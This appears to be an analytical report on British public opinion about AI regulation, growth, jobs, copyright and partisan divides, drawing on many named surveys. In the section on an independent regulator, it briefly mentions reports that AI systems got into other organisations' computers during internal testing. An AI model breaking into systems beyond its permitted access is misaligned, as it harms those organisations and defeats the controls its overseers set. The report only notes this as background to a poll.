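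Asking people whether they have heard of the AI Security Institute would overstate awareness of it, because some people would claim to recognise the name just because it sounds like a body that ought to exist. A pollster could estimate roughly how much of the claimed awareness was guesswork by adding an invented "National AI Standards Office" to a list of real bodies. The government's first tracker included a similar invented item, "neural turbines".

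### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

Most Britons want the government to have powers over risky AI systems but doubt its ability to control AI. *UK Compass* asked respondents to choose between trusting leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily and giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems. Respondents chose government powers by 78% to 10%, with 11% unsure. Since 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, at least 58% of adults must have held both views.

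People can want the government to oversee AI companies while doubting that it will do the job well, just as they can want the police to investigate a burglary with little hope that they will catch the burglar. Chioma, a policy researcher who took part in a *UK Compass* focus group, argued that "the only entity that can make rules is government" and that people should therefore demand a more capable one. The survey question also offered only one alternative to government, which was to trust the companies.

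The groups that trust the government most do not seem to be the keenest on regulation. People from ethnic minorities were about twice as likely as White British people to trust the government on AI (31% compared with 16%), but somewhat less likely to want strong regulation (79% compared with 86%). The survey's most anxious group, which the researchers called "Alarmed Populists", was among the strongest supporters of new laws, though only 3% of its members trusted the government to control AI. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers sorted people into groups partly by their trust.

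### A demand for an independent body?

People may want someone other than ministers to regulate AI companies. *UK Compass* leans towards this view, arguing that people think the government is capable enough but too influenced by the industry, and that they want leaders who will act independently of the industry. The survey figures establish the distrust but not the reason for it. *UK Compass* mainly supports its explanation with focus groups, and the members it quotes on this point were an NHS clinician, a civil servant and a policy researcher, who probably follow such matters more closely than most people. Savanta's 2023 poll is broader evidence, since most of its respondents also thought large technology companies had too much influence.

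The 89% who told the Ada Lovelace Institute that independent regulation was important may have been thinking only of independence from companies. A more recent poll suggests that people are not especially attached to outside experts. In August 2026, after reports that AI systems had got into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked which rules should be in place to prevent such incidents:

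| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Legal liability for companies whose AI causes damage | 64% |
| Stricter government regulation of AI testing | 61% |
| Independent third-party audits before deployment | 42% |
| Industry self-regulation and voluntary codes | 24% |

Support for government regulation was 19 points higher than support for independent audits, which suggests that keeping the government out was not people's main concern. Liability and government regulation had almost equal support, so people did not prefer the courts to regulators either.

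Respondents might also have taken "independent third-party audits" to mean audits by accountants whom the AI companies hire and pay, which is not what most people mean by an independent regulator. The public clearly wants a regulator that is independent of the industry. Neither *UK Compass* nor this poll offered a choice between a regulator that answers to ministers and one that does not, so it is unknown how much the public cares about independence from ministers.

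Despite distrust of the government, only 8% of respondents in the same poll said the government or regulators bore the most responsibility for incidents of this kind. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, and 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers.

### Or distrust of politicians in general?

A simpler explanation is that Britons have little trust in the government on most subjects, including AI. *UK Compass* cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute figure that 59% distrust the government in general. If all of those people also distrust it on AI, they account for about three-quarters of the 80% who do. Starmer's government was also unpopular when YouGov carried out the survey, which probably added to the total. Only about 44% of people who had voted Labour in 2024 would have done so again.

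The remaining 21 points suggest that AI makes the distrust worse. Some people may think the technology moves too fast or is too technical for officials, or that the companies are too rich and too American. But the two figures come from different surveys, and a scale that makes people choose between some trust and not much trust will record more distrust than one with a neutral middle option.

General distrust therefore probably explains most of the low confidence in the government on AI. It explains the 2023 results better than anger at one party does, since voters on both sides gave nearly the same answer. It cannot explain why people want the government to have more power over AI companies, but people who distrust the government could still want this if they think the companies would behave worse without government oversight.

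Both surveys predate Burnham's government, so they don't show whether a new prime minister who talks more about the dangers of AI has changed people's views. A pollster could separate doubts about AI policy from doubts about politicians by asking the same people how far they trust the government to regulate AI companies, banks and water companies. If people trusted the government no less to regulate AI companies than water companies, their distrust would have little to do with AI.

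## Do Britons put economic growth from AI before safety?

No, in each of the recent surveys described below, more people chose protection from AI's harms than faster AI development or adoption when they had to pick one. The lead ranged from seven to 75 percentage points, and it was smallest when the other option offered a specific benefit.

Many people expect AI to make the economy grow, but they fear for jobs, and most think the gains will go to people richer than themselves.

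### The government's case for growth

In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, Starmer's government argued that AI could make workers more productive, improve public services and bring investment to Britain. Ministers cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that the gains could average up to £47 billion a year over a decade if Britain fully embraced AI. The plan called for at least 20 times as much publicly funded computing power for research by 2030. It also proposed "growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity connections faster.

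Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* notes that the plan called Britain's existing approach to regulation "a source of strength". The plan also argued that good regulation could support growth by building trust.

Burnham's government still prefers voluntary cooperation with frontier developers to a domestic law. It also uses AI itself, for example to find weaknesses in government software. But its main announcements in the autumn of 2026 were about security and international rules, so they are weak evidence of how much of the building programme will continue.

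### A risk or an opportunity for the economy?

Five months after the plan came out, few people shared its optimism. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) reports an Ipsos survey of 3,727 people aged 16 and over from a randomly recruited panel, conducted between 30 May and 4 June 2025. In the survey, 39% saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy and 20% mainly as an opportunity, while 59% saw it as a risk to national security. Ipsos's own summary, *What the UK thinks about AI*, described many people as cautious and wanting to know more about AI's effects.

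A year earlier, Public First's survey for the Center for Data Innovation had found more optimism. ITIF reported that people were more likely than not to expect AI to help the economy, although 66% thought it likely to increase unemployment. Both sponsors favour wide adoption of AI, so their interests do not explain the difference. Opinion may have become more negative, but the questions also differed. Someone can expect AI to help the economy on balance and still see it as a risk.

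The December 2025 survey for Diffusion shows how people can hold both views. Those who expected AI to help economic growth outnumbered those who expected it to harm growth by six points. For workplace productivity, the lead was 23 points. But 74% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and only 10% thought it would create them. 68% thought the wealthiest households and corporations would benefit most, while 10% named working people and the middle class.

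The Tony Blair Institute also asked what stopped people from using generative AI. The most common answer was a lack of trust in its content (38%), followed by concerns about privacy (32%) and ethics (28%). Few people mentioned cost (15%) or lack of access (3%), and those over 55 most often said they weren't interested. The institute's summary describes the top answer more broadly, as a lack of trust in AI. People who doubt a chatbot's facts want it to be more accurate, which a law against catastrophic risks would do little to achieve.

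Attitudes to AI varied greatly with how much people used it. Among workers, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. After controlling for age, income, education and other traits, the institute found that weekly users were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity for society. It acknowledged that people who already like AI may be more inclined to use it. Even so, it suggested that adoption could lead to further adoption, which would happen only if using AI makes people view it more favourably.

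Using AI does not reassure everyone. In two of the six groups in the Diffusion survey, the "Pragmatic Sceptics" and the "Market Optimists", about four in five people had used AI, but 81% of the sceptics were concerned about its future, compared with 27% of the optimists. The size of that gap means little, because concern helped to define the groups. But the sceptics make up 16% of adults, so many people who have used AI are still worried about it.

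The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, wants rapid adoption of AI. Jakob Mökander, its director of science and technology policy, said that Britain "simply can't ignore the opportunity AI presents for growth", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. The Blair institute treats public scepticism as an obstacle to the government's plans and recommends training, public events and better examples to reduce it. It opposes a single large AI bill, though it wants ministers to close gaps in existing law and give regulators more money. Its finding on the economy is more credible because it had no reason to want a gloomy result.

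### Jobs, recession and unrest

In April 2026, King's College London examined fears about jobs. For the study, Opinium surveyed four groups: 2,000 members of the public aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students, and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten employees.

| View | Public | Aged 16 to 29 | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment | 57% | 56% | 55% | 37% |
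| AI is likely to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years | 56% | 57% | 63% | 59% |
| If AI causes widespread job losses, the effects will be worse than a normal recession | 50% | 50% | 56% | 39% |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 28% | 34% | 10% |

Employers were much less likely than the public to expect mass unemployment, but slightly more likely to expect half of all entry-level office jobs to disappear, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast in 2025. Only 26% of employers expected AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles in their own organisations within three years.

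Some of these questions made gloomy answers more likely. On jobs, people could say either that AI would eliminate "far more jobs" than it created or that it would create at least as many as it eliminated. Anyone who expected a modest net loss had to choose an answer that didn't fit or say "don't know", an option 26% of the public chose. People answering the recession question were told to suppose that widespread job losses had already happened, so the 50% is not a forecast. On unrest, 31% of the public didn't know, and another 31% thought AI would eliminate jobs too slowly to cause it.

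People were also less worried about themselves. Among workers, 38% were worried that AI would replace their own job and 55% were not.

The public favoured each remedy that King's College London tested. By 53% to 27%, people wanted the government to guarantee retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, rather than leave individuals mainly responsible for keeping their skills up to date. By 53% to 21%, they wanted companies that replace workers with AI to pay a tax to fund retraining, even if this slowed adoption. By 58% to 16%, they thought workers whom AI made more productive should get higher pay, rather than employers keeping the gains.

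In the same survey, 53% of the public preferred protecting jobs and working conditions, even if that meant slower AI adoption and weaker growth. Another 22% preferred encouraging businesses to adopt AI and accepting some job losses, and 25% were unsure. Employers were almost evenly split, at 48% to 47%.

The researchers drew different lessons from their findings. Elena Simperl said in a statement from King's College London that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI", while Bobby Duffy said the public's instinct was to "move more carefully". Duffy's reading fits the figures better, because majorities accepted slower development in return for regulation and slower adoption in return for job protection. In the survey for Diffusion, 65% thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly.

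### The six choices in the UK AI Compass

The Diffusion survey, known as the UK AI Compass, has the largest set of forced-choice questions. YouGov interviewed 2,911 adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The analysis covers 2,774 of them because the researchers gave no weight to people who declined to state their ethnicity or education.

YouGov interviewed extra Black and Asian adults and extra voters in marginal seats, then gave their answers less weight in the national results. This is partly why the margin of error is 2.7 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 1,300 people.

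Stone (2026) wrote in *The UK AI Compass* that philanthropy paid for the work and that no funder influenced what the researchers examined or found. Diffusion's web page about the study, also titled *UK AI Compass*, names the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, as a partner. Stone's report is also a campaigning guide that advises politicians to back a strong independent regulator and suggests which words will win support for one. The percentages come from a reputable pollster, but the report's interpretation of them deserves more caution.

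Each question set two positions side by side, with an argument for both:

| Protective option | Other option | Protective | Other | Unsure | Protective share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI | Trust leading companies to manage safety voluntarily | 78% | 10% | 11% | 89% |
| Avoid dependence on American AI | Use American AI to stay at the cutting edge | 69% | 15% | 16% | 82% |
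| Creators must give permission and receive payment | Lawful access to copyrighted work keeps Britain competitive | 70% | 17% | 14% | 80% |
| Restrict children's use of AI tools | Let children use them to prepare for a digital world | 67% | 23% | 11% | 74% |
| No national digital identity, because of tracking | A digital identity makes services easier to use | 51% | 35% | 14% | 59% |
| No NHS data for private companies, even if anonymised | Share anonymised data to develop treatments | 48% | 41% | 11% | 54% |

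Stone summarised these as six choices between safety and economic opportunity in which people "pick safety every time". That describes some of the questions poorly: a national digital identity, for example, is mainly an issue of privacy and convenience. Only the questions on copyright and American technology came close to mentioning the economy, and they referred to competitiveness and the cutting edge, not wages or living standards.

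Answers to the question on American AI are particularly hard to interpret as opposition to growth. Someone who wants Britain to depend less on American companies may want it to build more AI of its own, which was also an aim of the Action Plan. When Diffusion asked a third of the sample how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI capabilities, without mentioning the cost, 53% said very or extremely important. The figure was 63% among another third, who saw the same question with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added.

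### How much difference does the alternative make?

A simple support question shows whether people like an idea. In the government's 2025–26 survey, 80% agreed that legislation was needed to make AI safer. A forced choice removes the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, because choosing one statement means rejecting the other. But it measures how much people value growth only if the other statement offers something worth having.

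| Protective option | What the other option offered | Result | Protective share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong laws to make companies keep AI safe (Diffusion) | Companies free to innovate without more rules | 85% to 10% | 89% |
| Close regulation, even if innovation slows (King's College London) | The fastest possible development, even if it risks unintended harm | 66% to 13% | 84% |
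| Protecting jobs, even if growth is weaker (King's College London) | Economic growth, even if some jobs go | 53% to 22% | 71% |
| No NHS data for private companies (Diffusion) | New treatments | 48% to 41% | 54% |

In the first question, the statement favouring companies relied on trust in them and offered no benefit beyond innovation itself. The second question is fairer because it stated a downside for both options. It produced a smaller lead, mostly because 21% of people said they didn't know. Among those who chose, support for regulation was only five points lower than support for strong laws.

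More people chose growth when the alternative was protecting jobs, and even more chose medical treatments. Part of this must be due to the change of subject, since objecting to a company having your health records is different from wanting a law on AI. Still, the pattern suggests that people weigh what they are offered. The NHS result is also close enough to be uncertain, because its seven-point lead has a margin of error of about five points.

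Majority support for regulation seems to hold up well across different question wordings, but the size of the majority does not. Stone argued that this support "is not an artefact of how you ask the question" and described four results as a rising line: 62% and 72% in the Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys, 89% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's later poll, and 85% in this one. These figures all point in the same direction, but they do not form a trend because they measure different things. The first two measure what would make people comfortable, the third measures willingness to wait for proof of safety, and the fourth comes from a choice between two statements.

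None of the questions in the table required people to weigh economic growth against the dangers of frontier AI. A pollster could do this by asking whether people would give up a stated amount of household income so that AISI could test each new frontier model for three months before its release.

### Testing the argument for growth

Diffusion also tested how persuasive people found five short arguments about AI policy. Respondents listened to recordings of the arguments in random order. As each one played, they moved a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. Afterwards they gave each argument a considered rating.

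The growth message was a promise to make Britain a leader in trusted AI through a flexible approach with clear rules based on risk. It had the highest rating of the five after ten seconds, at 62.5, and ended at 68.7. But its average in the later ratings was 67.1, the lowest of the five, compared with 75.4 for the message on copyright, 72.7 for the one on an independent regulator and 72.2 for the one on giving workers a say in how employers use AI.

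Diffusion concluded that hopeful messages fail when they name neither someone responsible nor a clear remedy, and it advised politicians to avoid leading with growth. Five messages are limited evidence for these conclusions. The growth message lost less than two points on average, and a score of 67 is well above neutral. The scripts also differed in force. The copyright recording called the companies' behaviour "robbery", while the growth recording attacked nobody, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

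After reflection, Market Optimists raised their score for the growth message from 65 to 75, while the most anxious group lowered theirs from 64 to 61.

The message about keeping AI under human control in the long term was the least persuasive while people were listening, ending at 66.1. It recovered in the later ratings, but people did not warm to every argument about safety. One focus group participant called this message "scaremongering" and compared it to the fears about computers failing in the year 2000. People seem to prefer protection from harms they can already picture, such as losing a job or having their work copied.

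The Tony Blair Institute also thinks ministers talk about growth in the wrong way, though it supports their plans. It found that forecasts of national income and counts of data centres mean little to people who cannot see how AI will improve their own lives. It recommended promising personal benefits, such as a medical appointment nine days sooner. Diffusion replied that such examples may encourage people to use AI but do less to build political support. Diffusion's growth message is an imperfect test of the institute's advice, because it made a general case for innovation and did not promise a personal benefit.

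### Public services and data centres

Opinion on AI in public services depends heavily on the service and the task. In the Tony Blair Institute survey, 37% were comfortable with AI tutors in secondary schools and 30% in primary schools. The institute also cites earlier Ipsos polling in which 66% were comfortable with AI analysing traffic data to improve road flow, compared with 10% for using AI to target political advertising. In Nesta's 2025 survey, more people wanted to keep AI out of the public sector than wanted it widely adopted there.

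Health data may be the part of the plan for which it is hardest to win public support, because opponents feel more strongly than supporters. In the Diffusion survey, 27% strongly preferred to keep NHS data from private companies, while 11% strongly preferred to share it. People answered this way even though the question mentioned anonymised data, trusted partners and new treatments, which are all good reasons to favour sharing.

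Focus group members were more open to AI that filled gaps in failing services. One participant, who ran a children's mental health service in Scotland, was testing a system that might cut a suicidal teenager's wait for a first appointment from 18 weeks to 12. Participants wanted such projects to serve the public interest, and they turned against AI when they thought companies would benefit most.

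These surveys provide only indirect evidence on data centres. Stone reports that 47% were extremely or very concerned that AI would increase energy or water bills, ranking this 11th of 14 possible effects. King's College London found that 30% expected AI to lead to more efficient and sustainable use of natural resources, while 38% disagreed and a third didn't know. Concern about bills may not predict whether someone would accept a data centre nearby, because they might also weigh the jobs it brought, the noise and the loss of farmland.

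### Would rules make people use AI more?

If regulation made people more willing to use AI, ministers could pursue safety and growth together. The Tony Blair Institute calls the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy". Ipsos similarly describes progress on regulation as essential to increasing trust and acceptance in *Navigating the AI Transition*. The best-known evidence is that 72% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI.

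The Tony Blair Institute also compared 30 countries using Ipsos data and found that people tend to be more excited about AI where more of them trust the government to regulate it. This counts against the idea that regulation necessarily dampens enthusiasm. But the comparison measures trust in regulators, not how strict the rules are, and people who trust their government may simply be more optimistic about many things. In Britain, where only 18% trusted the government to control AI, a new law might do little to raise confidence until people saw it enforced.

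How comfortable people say they are with AI is also a weak guide to whether they use it. King's College London found that 48% would rather avoid technologies based on AI, but only 26% disagreed that they would use AI in the future. At least 22% would therefore rather avoid AI but did not rule out using it. Use has grown quickly since 2023 without a British law on AI, and by October 2026 half of people used it every week. Widespread use evidently does not require rules, although they might still persuade some of those who hold back to use it.

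Many people also don't decide for themselves whether to use AI. Among the employers, 64% said investors, shareholders or senior leaders were encouraging their organisation to use it. Asked what held back wider adoption, 36% named risks such as errors and bias, 29% cost, 24% regulatory or legal concerns and 23% resistance from staff. Good rules might ease the worry about errors and win over some reluctant staff. The employers who named regulatory or legal concerns may want fewer rules or clearer ones.

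The Tony Blair Institute uses the history of genetically modified food to show that public suspicion can keep a useful technology out of the market. Strict rules don't necessarily bring acceptance. The European Union has long had one of the world's strictest approval systems for genetically modified crops, and many European shoppers still don't want them. Medicines are a more hopeful example. Most people take them without reading the trial results because they trust the regulator to have read them.

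AI could follow either path. The effect of rules probably depends on whether they address people's reasons for avoiding AI. Someone who avoids chatbots because they invent facts might use one that had been tested against an accuracy standard, and a patient who worries about privacy might share data if there were an enforceable ban on reselling it. A law on frontier AI addresses neither concern, so the main argument for one is the harm it could prevent. Researchers could test the wider claim by tracking how many people use a service before and after new rules take effect, and comparing the change with the change at a similar service whose rules stayed the same.

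## Where did the public stand in the fight over AI and copyright?

Most people sided with the creators. In a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults, 67% said technology companies should have to pay for creators' content they had used, and 9% said they should not. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, a publisher with an interest in the answer, commissioned the poll, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. Interested parties also paid for much of the other polling, and a trade body for technology companies got a result more favourable to the industry by asking a different question.

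### Copying, licences and opting out

To train a generative AI model, a developer collects a huge number of works, often billions, and runs them through the model, adjusting its internal numbers to capture patterns in language, images or sound. The developer copies the works during training, even if the finished model doesn't contain any of them, and copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it.

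Since 2014, British law has allowed people to copy works for computer analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain usually needs licences. Most large models are trained elsewhere, often in the United States, where companies argue that the law already lets them use publicly available works.

The government opened a consultation on 17 December 2024 with four options:

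- leave the law as it was
- strengthen copyright, so that developers needed a licence in all cases
- create a broad exception, so that developers could copy any work they had lawful access to
- create the same exception but let owners opt out, with more transparency about training

Ministers preferred the exception with an opt-out, which would let a developer copy a public web page unless the owner had reserved the rights in a form that software could read. Many websites already use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but a photographer has no control over the other sites where copies of a picture appear. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that opting out large volumes of work would be "impossible", according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Several AI developers also disliked the plan, because they thought that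 if opting out became easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would be of little use.

Creators' groups wanted licensing instead, backed by a legal duty on developers to disclose which works they had used, because rights holders can't charge for uses they don't know about. Some licensing was already happening, and the Independent Publishers' Guild said 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. But individual writers and illustrators had seen few deals that benefited them, and their representatives expected any payments to be very small.

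### Kidron's amendments

Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, supported creators during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about other uses of data. Her amendments would have made AI developers reveal which copyright works they had used, and an early version would also have applied British copyright law to models trained abroad but sold in Britain. Rights holders wanted detailed disclosure. In its *BCC Copyright and AI Submission*, the British Copyright Council asked for information on how and when developers accessed copyright works and how they collected their data.

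The Lords defeated the government over AI and copyright at least four times in 2025, but the Commons, where Labour had a large majority, removed the peers' changes each time. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* describes the compromise that ended this "ping pong". The government agreed to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI by 18 March 2026. The peers gained little beyond this deadline, as the bill became law in June 2025 without a duty to disclose.

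### What the polls asked

The BPI, which represents British record companies, published its own survey in April 2025, during the parliamentary fight (BPI's *New survey reveals UK fans want greater transparency over AI generated music* (2025)). In February 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, published a poll by Freshwater Strategy (CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026)). YouGov's international study *Trust or trepidation* covered labelling.

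| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Statement or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge University Press & Assessment | 2024 or later | 2,221 adults | Companies should pay for creators' content they have used | 67% for, 9% against |
| BPI | Published April 2025 | Over 1,750 UK music consumers | AI should not use an artist's music or vocals without permission | 78.5% agree |
| BPI | Published April 2025 | Over 1,750 UK music consumers | An AI system should list the music used to train it | 72.7% agree |
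| YouGov | December 2024 to January 2025 | 2,000 people, Great Britain | It is important to state when generative AI has been used | 86% agree |
| CCIA | Published February 2026 | British voters | AI models may learn from publicly available online content | Supporters lead by 14 points |

The BPI's figures on permission are the highest, but there are reasons to discount them a little. The survey asked music listeners whether they agreed with positions the industry was campaigning for. The statement on permission also mentioned vocals, so someone who disliked a computer imitating a favourite singer could agree with it without having any view on training. Nearly half of respondents (48.6%) also thought artists should be able to use AI tools in music, as long as the artists stayed in control.

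The BPI's 72.7% is the only figure in the table that bears on Kidron's disclosure proposal. YouGov's 86% is about labelling what AI produces, and a songwriter could not learn from a label on an AI-generated song whether a developer had copied an album.

The best check on the creative industries' polls is the forced-choice question in Diffusion's survey, where 70% chose permission and payment for creators over an argument about British competitiveness. Diffusion had no stake in publishing or music, though it did favour stronger regulation. While 36% strongly preferred the creators' side, only 3% strongly preferred the competitiveness argument. Diffusion's two accounts of the result differ. UK AI Compass' *The UK wants AI built for us, not over us* reports that creators "must give permission and be paid", while the full report describes support for "restrictions" on using copyrighted or public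 data. The government's planned opt-out is also a restriction, so the looser description would include some people who could have accepted it.

Diffusion also wrote that fewer than one in five people supported the opt-out. That goes beyond the evidence, because its question did not include one. The other polls in the table did not cover it either. They show that most people favour permission and payment in principle, so they would probably have disliked the government's plan, but some might have thought a simple and reliable opt-out gave creators enough control.

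YouGov has also asked, in two unsponsored polls with the same wording, when AI companies should be free to "scrape" the work of artists and publishers to train their models. It polled 5,406 adults in Great Britain on 18 October 2024 (YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024)) and 9,816 on 7 March 2026 (YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2026)). None of the five answers attracted a majority in either poll, but the public was not necessarily evenly split, since more than one answer can favour the same side.

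No answer's share moved by more than four points between the two polls, even though the 17 months between them included the consultation, the battle in the Lords, a newspaper campaign and a silent protest album backed by more than 1,000 musicians. With samples this large, a change of three or four points is probably real, but it is small given so much publicity.

None of these polls reports how many people had followed the dispute. YouGov explained in brackets what scraping was, evidently because it did not expect everyone to know.

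### The technology companies' argument

The companies argue on principle that a model learns from a work much as a person does. People read books and listen to songs, use what they have learned to earn a living, and owe the authors nothing further. Vinous Ali, one of several technology industry witnesses before a Lords committee, described training as "the permission to learn on a machine-level scale" in evidence published by UK Parliament. Ali was comfortable with considering copyright in a model's output but objected to applying it to the learning.

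The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because copyright has never depended on whether someone learned from a work. Developers normally copy the books they use, which someone reading a library book does not do. A reader also cannot produce thousands of competing books a day. But the companies are right that copyright does not protect facts and ideas, and data mining exceptions exist so that people can extract them by machine.

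Their practical argument is that strict rules in Britain would push the work abroad without protecting anyone. The Startup Coalition told the government that developers would train models on British material whether or not its owners had opted out, and that the only effect of strict rules would be that Britain missed the economic benefit. In a J L Partners survey of 500 developers, investors and others in the British AI sector, 94% said their work relied on models built with this kind of copying, according to CCIA's *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation*. The survey shows that the industry depends on such copying, but it did not measure public opinion.

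The UK government doubted that an opt-out exception would bring much AI training to Britain, because energy costs, computing power and the law in other countries matter too. A British licensing rule may likewise earn British authors little from the largest models if developers train them abroad anyway.

Getty Images' case against Stability AI shows the difficulty. The High Court held that a model trained abroad and brought into Britain could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained copies of the works, and Getty had not shown that Stability's image generator did. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in late 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

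CCIA's poll presented a milder version of the companies' case. The question, as the association describes it, covered "publicly available online content such as websites, blogs, news articles, forums, and images", and mentioned neither copyright nor payment. Most news articles and photographs online are under copyright, even though "publicly available" sounds like "free to use". A person could support letting AI learn from such material and still think the companies should pay for it, so this result does not contradict the 67%.

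Supporters led by 14 points overall in the poll and by 37 points among the 68% of voters who used AI assistants, which implies that opponents led by about 35 points among everyone else. CCIA expects the political case for its position to strengthen as more people use AI. That would follow if using AI changed people's minds, but users may have been more supportive before they started using it.

None of these polls told people that developers could train their models abroad and then asked whether they still wanted licensing in Britain. Some might have said licensing was pointless, and others that British companies should pay regardless.

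### Why the consultation was not a poll

The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses. The government published two counts of the options respondents preferred. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) covered only the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form, while its March 2026 report also included preferences that officials could identify in emails.

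| Option | Online responses only | With emails |
|---|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law unchanged | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| Broad exception without an opt-out | 0.5% | – |

The consultation on AI and copyright cannot show what share of the public agreed with the government, although TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* put the figure at just 3%. Anyone could respond, and most who did had something to lose. The government itself said the result partly reflected the large response from individual creators and the creative industries. More than 3,000 responses were based on templates from campaigning organisations.

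A random sample of 10,000 would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct the bias when people select themselves. If 70 people in every 100 favour licensing and 30 don't, and the supporters are ten times as likely to respond, about 96% of the responses will favour licensing. The opinion polls suggest roughly this kind of distortion, because about two-thirds of people in them supported payment, 9% to 17% opposed it, and many were unsure.

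A consultation instead collects arguments and practical objections from people who know the subject. This one did that well, showing, for example, that the opt-out had critics in the technology industry as well as among artists. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigned against the exception, told CMU (2025) that the message "could not be clearer", which was fair as a description of what the creative industries thought.

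### The government backs down

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told Parliament in December 2025 that there was "no clear consensus", LBC reported. On 18 March 2026 she said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. The report published that day dropped the opt-out plan but did not adopt the creators' alternative. Ministers would work with industry on voluntary good practice for disclosure, watch how disclosure laws worked abroad, and stay out of the licensing market for now.

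The government's stated reasons for its retreat were the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI industry and in other countries. It did not cite opinion polls. SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026) likewise describes how the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the plan. Wider public support may have helped peers and musicians keep up the pressure, but organised opposition is enough to explain the retreat.

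Burnham's government has kept to the same position. In April 2026, Phelan's parliamentary petition *Protect creators' rights* called for a legal duty to disclose the copyright works used in training. It passed 10,000 signatures in August, enough to require a reply but well short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The business department replied on 27 August that it was still considering a legal duty, and that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and would support both industries and the wider economy.

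Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, wrote to ministers on 13 October to ask which department now led on AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked what had happened to the consultation on digital replicas, AI imitations of real people's voices and faces, which the government had promised for the summer.

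## How do party, class, age and sex divide opinion?

People on the left and right disagree sharply about a few uses of AI, such as software that assesses benefit claims, but much less about whether AI needs rules. Use of AI varies widely with age and education, but worry about it varies much less. Women are less enthusiastic about AI than men, even among students.

### Two political scales

The most careful political analysis is by Sippy and colleagues, in the British Social Attitudes report of July 2025. They used the 2024 Ada Lovelace and Turing survey and placed people on two scales rather than comparing party supporters. The left-right scale is based on questions such as whether the government should redistribute income to the less well-off, and the libertarian-authoritarian scale on questions such as whether lawbreakers should get stiffer sentences. "Libertarian" here means socially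 liberal, so it can include socialists.

On each scale, the researchers compared the third of respondents at one end with the third at the other, about 1,080 people in each group. The table gives each group's average net score, which is positive when perceived benefit outweighs concern.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
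| Welfare assessment | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loan assessment | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Cancer detection | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People on the right were more favourable than people on the left to every use except driverless cars, mainly because they were less worried. For example, 36% of the left and 35% of the right thought mental health chatbots beneficial, but 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned about them. The left worried more about unfairness and jobs. Among the left and right respectively, 63% and 45% feared false accusations from facial recognition, 23% and 8% feared discrimination in welfare assessment, and 62% and 44% feared job losses from robotic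 care assistants.

Sippy and colleagues suggest that AI in public services may divide people more than AI that companies sell to consumers. Two of the eight uses don't fit this pattern. Cancer detection, which in Britain would mostly happen in the NHS, hardly divided people, while loan assessment, which private lenders do, produced the third-largest gap between left and right. The three most divisive uses all involve judging someone as a suspect, a claimant or a borrower. Left and right already disagree about how strict such judgements should be when humans make them.

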